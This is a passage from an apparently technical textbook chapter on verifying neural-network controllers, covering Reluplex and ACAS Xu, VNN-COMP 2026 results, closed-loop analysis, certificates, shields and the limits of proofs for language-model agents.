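3. *Solve each remaining case.* If both units are inactive, u = 1. If only a is active, x lies between −2 and 2 and u = −x/2, which stays within the limits. If both are active, u = −1.

This completes the proof for infinitely many inputs. If a claim is false, the same method finds a counterexample. Suppose we claim that u is at most −0.6 whenever x is between 1 and 4. The first step shows that a is always active, so we only need to split b into cases. In the case where b is inactive, x = 1 gives u = −0.5, which violates the claim. Running the network on x = 1 confirms this.

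Better bounds reduce the need for splits. Instead of treating a and b as independent, a tool can enclose each unit's bent graph between two straight lines. In the first example, a is never less than (x + 2)/4, and b is never more than (x + 4)/4. Substituting both gives

u ≤ 1 − (x + 2)/8 + (x + 4)/8 = 1.25.

This limit is much closer to the true maximum of 1 than the earlier limit of 2, and it required no split. The line below a can have any slope from 0 to 1, and modern tools search for the slope that gives the tightest limit.

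### What Reluplex proved

A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that avoids checking most of them. The method looks for an input that violates the desired property. It starts with values that may break the rules of some units and repairs them one at a time. In the experiments, it split a unit into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

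They applied it to the 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers, and tested ten properties:

| Situation and required response | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unresolved | 4.6 days |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
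| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | unresolved | time limit reached |
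| Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| Intruder near after a weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

One of the two violated properties exposed a real fault. At large vertical separation, the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 violations of the other property turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away, which the property wrongly ruled out.

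The time a proof takes also depends on how large a range of inputs it covers. For one test input, Katz and colleagues proved within 6 seconds that the advisory stays the same if each input changes by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only in small networks, because it requires comparing two copies of the network.

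### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues prove that finding a violation is NP-complete, by turning a 3SAT puzzle into a network. Each clause has three conditions, which are 1 if they hold and 0 if they don't. One ReLU per clause computes

max(0, 1 − the sum of the three conditions),

which is 1 if no condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts this from 1 to get the clause's result, then adds up the results of all the clauses. For the four-clause puzzle used earlier, the total is 4 when p is true and 3 when p is false. Asking whether the total can ever reach 4 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Since a network also accepts fractions as inputs, the full proof adds units that force each input close to 0 or 1.

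A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. As with planning, this is a worst-case result, and many actual networks are much easier to verify.

If a verification tool reports a violation, users can quickly confirm it by running the network on one input. They have no comparably quick check when the tool reports that no violation exists, so they have to trust the tool. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex rounds numbers during its calculations, so its proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

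### How large a network tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on standard problems. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, including the five that Reluplex had left unresolved, within a limit of 116 seconds per case. The whole set therefore takes at most six hours, while Reluplex needed about ten days for the cases it settled. Part of the speedup comes from graphics processors.

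Network size is a poor measure of difficulty, as these problems from the competition show:

| Network | Parameters | Range of inputs | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | pixel changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
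| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | all states within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | large sets of states | 80 of 80 |

The result for 138 million parameters concerns only variations of individual images, so a proof shows that the classifier's answer is stable near one image and doesn't cover others. The quadrotor network is 500,000 times smaller, yet only two tools settled all 80 of its cases, and the next best settled 9. The type of network also matters. No tool proved any property of three traffic-sign classifiers with one to two million mostly binary parameters, though the best tool found violations in 36 of 45 cases.

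Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool made such errors 955 times, the fourth-placed tool 94 times and the winner once. The organizers test for these errors partly with 100 networks built from 3SAT problems whose answers they know. In the long term, they want tools to produce proofs that an independent program can check.

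### Safe responses and safe flights

A network can respond correctly in every state covered by a proof and still lead to a collision. One of the properties that Katz and colleagues proved for 42 networks concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, with the two aircraft approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. The networks never advise "clear of conflict" here, which is correct. But if the aircraft are at the same height, they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft less than 30 feet sideways in that time. Any horizontal distance under 500 feet counts as a near-collision, so the aircraft needed to turn much earlier.

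The two-neuron controller shows another way correct responses can fail. It always pushes the state towards 0, and its output always stays within the limits. If the next state is x + u, the controller works well. But if the motor is five times as strong as the designer assumed, the next state is x + 5u. Starting from 1, the state moves to −1.5, then 2.25, then −2.75, and then alternates between 2.25 and −2.75 forever. Every proof about the network alone still holds, because the network hasn't changed.

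*Closed-loop* analysis studies the controller together with the system it controls, over many steps. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied it to the ACAS Xu networks by working backwards from near-collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
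3. Round these earlier states, run the network on every rounded state, and keep those in which it would give that advisory.
4. Repeat this for earlier and earlier states until none are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and thus outside the system's range.

If no chain of states reaches the outside, an aircraft that rounds its measurements in this way is safe. If a chain does reach it, Bak and Tran use finer rounding and look for a collision that also happens without rounding.

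They assumed favorable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. Even so, they found cases where the original networks led to collisions. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. The networks are an early prototype, so these collisions are weak evidence about the final product, but they show that the earlier proofs could not have established safety.

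Rounding the inputs turns the network back into a table. The analysis only has to run the network on each combination of rounded inputs, so it works for networks of any size or design. However, the number of inputs limits the method. If each input has 100 rounded values, five inputs have 10 billion combinations and twenty have 10⁴⁰.

A *certificate* is a quantity whose behavior over a single step guarantees something about every later step, which can remove the need to follow long chains of states. The number of moves left in the blocks-world table is such a quantity. For the two-neuron controller with the correct motor, the distance from 0 is a certificate. This distance halves at each step between −2 and 2 and falls by 1 at each step further out, so the state always approaches 0.

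For more complicated systems, engineers train a second network as the certificate, then verify its properties over all relevant states. The last two rows of the competition table come from such problems. In the quadrotor problem, the required properties were proved in 68 cases and violated in 12, but a small network approximated the aircraft's motion. A certificate for that approximation may not hold for a real quadrotor, just as a valid plan may fail when its model is wrong.

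### Neural policies in planning domains

Planning domains have discrete actions and often far too many states to list. *Predicate abstraction* groups the states by which of a few conditions they satisfy. A verification tool then determines whether the policy can take the agent from one group to another.

Suppose a network drives a delivery truck, which uses one unit of fuel per mile and must never run out away from its depot. If the analysis checks only that some fuel is left, it finds a possible failure, because a truck five miles out with one unit of fuel will soon be stranded. But the truck might never get into that state. It is better to check that the truck has enough fuel to return. If it starts with enough, and every move the network makes from a state with enough fuel still leaves enough, the truck can never be stranded.

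In 2022, Marcel Vinzent, Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann adapted this method to neural action policies. It can take a lot of computation, since k questions produce up to 2ᵏ groups, and each possible transition between groups requires a proof about the network. Finding useful questions is also difficult. A truck that never leaves the depot is safe, so proving safety does not prove that the truck delivers anything.

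#### Replacing the network with a tree

Another approach is to train a decision tree to imitate the network, then verify the tree. Each branch ends in one action for a simple range of inputs, so a checker can examine the branches one by one. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained such trees on the network's actions in states the trees reached while controlling the system. This makes an imitator's mistakes less likely to lead it into unfamiliar states.

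The proof applies only to the tree, so the tree has to run in place of the network. The tree may also be much larger than the network. To compute the parity of 20 bits, a tree that tests one bit at a time needs about a million (2²⁰) branches, while a circuit needs 19 comparisons. The ACAS Xu trees were less accurate than the network even at 40 times its size.

#### Checking each action at run time

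A *shield* is a program that checks whether each action is safe before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that fails the check. This makes a proof about the network unnecessary, so the network can be any size. For the truck, the shield only has to block driving away from the depot when too little fuel would remain for the return.

The shield must intervene while the agent can still avoid failure. If it blocked only the move that would empty the tank, the truck could get five miles from the depot with one unit of fuel, and no action would bring it home. Designers therefore compute in advance the states from which the agent can always stay safe, which requires an accurate model.

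A perfect shield can be as hard to build as a complete policy. In a 3SAT world, it would have to block exactly the variable settings that make the goal unreachable. An agent could then solve any solvable puzzle by trying settings and keeping those the shield allows. So if the usual conjecture holds, Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem also rules out a perfect shield that is both small and fast. A cautious shield that also blocks some harmless actions can be much simpler.

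### Proofs about learned rules

The rule-based policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote in 2026 are easier to analyze than a neural network. Drexler and colleagues proved that every run of all 43 policies ends, on any task in the domain. Like the argument that Peg Solitaire must end because each move removes a peg, each proof depends only on how the rules change a few quantities, so it holds for any number of objects.

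A policy that ends every run can still stop before reaching the goal. The proofs that the policies reach the goal cover only individual training tasks, from 9 tasks for the simplest domains to 1,331 for one Sokoban policy. Each proof requires more than finding one plan, because every action that an ordinary rule allows must lead to the goal.

Rules are not always easy for a person to understand, either. One policy has 2 rules, while a policy for Sokoban has 182 rules and 125 modes.

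### Language-model agents

Proofs about ranges of inputs are hard to extend to language-model agents. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and they don't form a simple range like speeds between two limits. Requirements such as "do not mislead the user" have no agreed formula. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of the people and websites that respond to the agent.

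The closest problem in the competition, safeNLP, concerns small classifiers that decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generate variations of a sentence with the same meaning and draw the smallest box that contains their lists. The tools then try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding violations in 662.

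However, a violation may be at a point that doesn't correspond to any actual sentence, and a variation nobody generated may be outside the box. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, not the language model that produces the numbers.

Methods that do not depend on the network's internals carry over much better. A simulator can check a plan that a language model wrote, and a shield can control the agent's access to files or payments. The shield should act on what a command does, because a harmless-looking command may run a program that deletes files. Designers can also have the model write a program or a set of rules and verify the result, as Drexler and colleagues did. They then don't have to prove anything about the model itself, but they do have to check every new program.

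### Examining a policy or a planner

A fixed policy's response to every state is settled before use, so engineers can look for violations without time pressure. This suits ACAS Xu, which has only a second between advisories. But the ten properties cover a small part of what the networks do, and a proof holds only for the exact weights the tool examined. If engineers retrain a network to fix one violation, they must prove all its other properties again.

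With a planner, engineers can read the goal and the model and correct either without retraining. They can also prove once, for every state and goal, that the planning program returns only plans that work in its model. A small independent checker can then confirm each plan before the agent acts. But nobody can inspect the plan in advance, because it does not exist until run time. The planner may also fail to find a plan in time, and a valid plan can have effects that engineers did not rule out in the goal. If the planner relies on a learned world model or value network, engineers again face the difficulty of proving properties of a network.

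If the requirement is simple and the model is accurate, checking each action or plan at run time usually takes less work than proving properties in advance, and it works for both designs. It requires enough time to run the check before acting and a safe alternative if the check fails. An aircraft 1,500 feet from an approaching intruder has neither, so its designers have to show beforehand that it will not get that close.
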